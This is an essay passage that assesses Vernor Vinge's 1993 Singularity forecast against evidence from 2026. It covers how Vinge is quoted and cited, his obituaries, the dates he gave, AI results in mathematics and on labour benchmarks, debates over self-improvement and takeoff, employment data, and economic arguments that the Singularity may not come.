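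In both versions of the essay, the line comes after the sentence about accelerating progress. Readers can also easily mistake it for the opening sentence, because Urban begins with it and several reprints leave out the abstract.

### A model quotation

A careful quotation keeps Vinge's "argue" and adds the cause:

In 1993 Vernor Vinge argued that humanity was "on the edge of change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", and that the cause was "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence".

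The citation for this wording is:

> Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", in *Vision-21: Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering in the Era of Cyberspace*, NASA Conference Publication 10129, 1993, pp. 11–22.

The citation for the bare assertion, which starts with "We are", is Vernor Vinge, "Technological Singularity", *Whole Earth Review*, no. 81, Winter 1993, pp. 88–95. The thirty-year sentence always needs the NASA citation, and if it appears beside the line, it also needs its own quotation marks and a note that it comes from the abstract.

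## Vinge's obituaries and the thirty-year forecast as of 2026

Vinge died on 20 March 2024 in La Jolla, California, aged 79. The thirty years in his abstract had ended almost exactly a year earlier, so his obituaries were an obvious place to judge the forecast. Of six obituaries from the technology, entertainment and science fiction press, only one judged it, and none quoted the line in full.

### Six obituaries

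Popular Science's *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died* came closest. It quotes the thirty-year sentence in full, then uses the last six words of the line, saying that Vinge likened the moment to the "rise of human life on Earth". This joins two claims that Vinge made separately. In the obituary, "the moment" is when the means to create superhuman intelligence arrive, but Vinge was describing the change that the new minds would cause.

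Popular Science also wrote that Vinge's visions had "arguably borne out almost to the exact year", citing the rapid advances in AI. But it acknowledged that many critics had argued, often convincingly, that artificial general intelligence was still out of reach. If they were right, the forecast had failed. The obituary closes with "a glut of technical riches", Vinge's description of a world in which superhuman intelligence never arrives.

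The other five quote neither sentence. Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, published *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), and SFWA, the main association of writers in the field, published *In Memoriam* (2024). Molly Templeton wrote *Vernor Vinge, 1944—2024* (2024) for the science fiction site Reactor. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction (2024) and the entertainment site TheWrap ran short notices.

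| Obituary | The line | Thirty-year sentence | Source given for the Singularity | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular Science | last six words | in full | 1983 and 1993 essays | arguably right, almost to the year |
| Locus | no | no | 1993 paper | none |
| SFWA | no | no | the year 1983 | none; the debate continues |
| Templeton | no | no | 1983 essay | none |
| TheWrap | no | no | 1993 paper, in a list of works | none |
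| The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction | no | no | none | none, but "prophet of the Singularity" |

None of the six obituaries is from a major newspaper, so they mainly show how Vinge's own field remembered him. Some of their details were inexact. Locus credited the 1993 paper with introducing the concept, though the *Omni* piece had appeared ten years earlier. SFWA described the Singularity as a point after which people could not turn back from the decisions of the intelligences they had created. This is close to Vinge's fear of losing control, but he defined the Singularity by the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

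The novelist John Scalzi offered a likely reason for the missing quotations in a tribute that both Popular Science and Templeton used. He wrote that the idea had become so common that "it doesn't feel like it has a progenitor". Readers who already knew the idea would have little need for the sentence that introduced it.

### Which date did Vinge give?

The 1993 paper contains three statements about time:

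- In the abstract, Vinge writes that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, so by March 2023.
- In the first section, he writes that he believes the creation itself will occur "during the next thirty years", and that he will be surprised if it comes before 2005 or after 2030.
- At the end of that section, he admits he would be more comfortable regarding these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which points to about 2013.

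The last of these is an aside about how he felt, so scoring it as a forecast would be unfair. But it suggests he privately expected the event towards the middle of his range.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims of this sort for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, 2005 to 2030, so that nobody could accuse him of moving the deadline. The dates probably come from hardware estimates. In August 1992 the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. That gives 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's range. Vinge also expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only once the hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

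In 1993, Vinge believed that superhuman intelligence would be created within thirty years. If none existed by March 2023, he was wrong. But he also said he would be surprised if it arrived after 2030, and the end of that year is still four years off.

The claim in the abstract is harder to judge because "technological means" can be read in several ways. If the phrase includes people working with good computers, which Vinge already counted as a route to superhumanity, the claim was true when he made it and so predicted nothing. If it means the ability to build a superhuman mind immediately, the claim was false in March 2023, because nobody could have done so.

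The interesting reading lies in between, and on that reading nobody can tell whether the forecast was right until a superhuman system exists. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 titled *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*. His list of AI milestones starts in the month that Vinge's thirty years ended, when an AI passed the bar exam. If someone builds a superhuman system in 2028 with the methods of 2023 and much more computing power, it would be fair to say that the means existed on time and people needed five years to use them. The means did not exist on time if the system turns out to need an idea that nobody had in 2023.

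### Superhuman at what?

By December 2026, AI could do some things that no person had managed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

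This is the best evidence so far for Vinge, though it fits one of his less famous predictions better than his main one. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). A mathematician and a machine together did what neither the profession nor the machine had done alone. That is a good example of intelligence amplification, which Vinge thought was the easier route to superhuman intelligence. A famous result in one subject is not enough to fulfill his main prediction of "entities with greater than human intelligence".

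The Remote Labor Index is a broader test, which gives AI agents real freelance projects from many trades and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. "Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), the paper that introduced it, reported that the best agent of the time scored 2.5%. "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison.

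Most people would probably score far below 41.3%, because no single freelancer has all the trades in the index. If the standard is one ordinary person, Claude Fable 5.2 may already be ahead. I. J. Good's standard was a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and a system that falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects is far from meeting that standard. Vinge never said which of the two he meant by "greater than human", but he described minds as far above us as we are above animals, which suggests a standard at least as demanding as Good's.

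The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that proofs are the right measure even within mathematics. He wrote in October 2026, a month before the Riemann proof but after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, on which as many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked. His example is Niels Henrik Abel's proof that no general formula built from roots can solve the equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by looking at the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His explanation transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks AI is good at Abel's kind of work, where the question and most of the concepts already exist, but has not shown that it can do Galois's.

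That distinction is real, and a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't remove it. But it is a much narrower objection than critics of AI had in 1993, when it was respectable to doubt that a machine could think at all. The distinction also may not last. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July of that year that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. If Tsimerman is right, this could happen before Vinge's date of 2030.

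### Has the takeoff started?

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In Vinge's terms, Altman was claiming that we are already past the edge of change.

Klainerman replies that people use "self-improvement" for several different achievements. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but it used a fixed learning method that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own software for writing code and tests each change on programming problems, and can thereby get better at making further changes. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the model it runs on. Each goes a step beyond the one before, but people chose the goals and tests for all three, and none has set off a self-sustaining acceleration.

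He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of a cell's parts, but reactions that work in isolation may fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has assembled a cell from scratch. He argues that better coding agents and better training algorithms may likewise not add up to a system that sustains its own progress.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Altman's claim, which was more modest than his slogan suggests. Klainerman records in a note that Altman expects AI to speed up research, including research on AI, and calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement, distinct from a system rewriting itself without human help. Both men could be right about the facts and still disagree about whether to call this a "takeoff".

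Klainerman's deeper objection is about new ideas. Developers train AI by having it reduce a measured error, and he asks what error anyone could have measured to get from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. Vinge's analogy with evolution offers an answer. Natural selection rewarded animals for surviving and reproducing, not for understanding gravity. That is a far cruder target than any used in an AI laboratory, yet it produced brains that could discover general relativity. Klainerman can resist this answer because he doubts that physical processes fully explain the mind. For anyone who thinks they do, his objection shows at most that present methods may be too weak, and leaves open whether stronger ones would work.

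There is some direct evidence of acceleration. In "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The result also goes against the logarithmic brake that Vinge worried about in 2005, at least for this one measure at one company.

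Vinge's runaway requires machines to do the improving, but a falling loss could also come from human researchers with a good idea and a larger budget. Clark reports that Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, so machines very likely contribute something. Still, he expects AI systems to design their own successors only by December 2028. That is a company founder's guess about his own industry, but if he is right, it would happen at least two years before the end of Vinge's range.

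Altman's takeoff is slower than the one Vinge found most frightening. Vinge thought the event would probably be faster than any previous technical revolution and might surprise even the people in the laboratory, whom he imagined protesting that "We were just tweaking some parameters". A takeoff that began in June 2025 would be eighteen months old by now, so it could only be what Vinge later called a soft takeoff.

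### Jobs and the spread of ideas

Vinge's labour-market symptoms are the easiest to check. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, truly productive work to belong to a steadily smaller elite, and the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" to finally come true.

The first two parts of this look about right inside one AI company, Anthropic. When Clark returned in February 2026 from several months of paternity leave, he found that some colleagues had stopped writing code and now managed and checked AI's work instead. He says Anthropic feels more like a company of 40,000 people than one of 4,000. The company has changed how many people it expects to hire for some teams, and it puts a higher value on very experienced staff and on young recruits who grew up with language models.

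The third part, mass unemployment, has not appeared in the US as a whole. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs" (HRD America, December 2026), though hiring had stalled, which is a bad sign for people looking for a first job. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (Fortune, December 2026). The bank also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend, so for now AI may have added more construction jobs than companies have openly cut because of it.

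The layoff count could be too high, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because they can quietly leave posts unfilled. Still, Vinge's "true technological unemployment" would show up in the unemployment rate even if the layoff count missed it.

His other sign was that radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. He said that ideas took decades to reach the wider culture when he began writing, but seemed to take about eighteen months by 1993, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The idea of the Singularity took much longer than that to become the commonplace that Scalzi described, but alarm about it now spreads quickly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused his former employers of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of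 human extinction. Klainerman reports that his posts had more than 170 million views within days. This is weak evidence for the forecast, because false ideas can spread just as fast.

### If no Singularity comes

Vinge also gave serious thought to the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists his 2007 talk "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which he gave for the Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking. He was still interested in the possibility that it would happen, and in 2012 he spoke on "Group Minds" at Singularity University.

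In 1993, Vinge wrote that a sign his forecast was failing would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s, which he thought would happen if people could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. In that case, computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up".

Something like the first half of this did happen. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. Chipmakers responded by running many processors in parallel, which happened to suit the neural networks behind today's AI. Total computing power kept growing, and Clark notes that companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on more of it. Vinge's own test therefore does not rule out the Singularity.

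In 2003 Vinge worried more about software, which people might never manage to organise on the necessary scale. Developers have partly avoided this problem by writing a fairly compact training procedure that produces a system far too complicated for anyone to have written by hand. Clark describes AI built this way as "more grown than made", and its developers don't fully understand it.

The economist John Quiggin thinks the Singularity is still a long way off. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", which restates Platt's old complaint. Most of the piece is his 2005 review of Kurzweil, and he thinks the review's analysis still applies. Twenty years from October 2026 would be well past Vinge's limit.

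A month later Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, made a more useful argument, based on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper. If halving the price doubles the quantity bought, total spending stays the same. Economists call this an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, each halving of the price raises spending by about 41%, so after ten halvings it is 32 times as large. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten halvings shrink spending to a thirty-second of its original level. Small differences in elasticity therefore decide whether AI takes over the economy or becomes very cheap and rather unimportant to it. For decades the elasticity has stayed so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has barely moved.

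Quiggin currently finds it a bit more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely alone, in which case most of the money invested in giant data centres would be lost, though he says "no one can tell for sure". His argument is about the size of an industry, and a superhuman mathematician could exist in either of the futures he considers. But a world where AI excelled in two or three fields and life otherwise went on as usual would be much closer to Vinge's glut of technical riches than to the rise of humankind.
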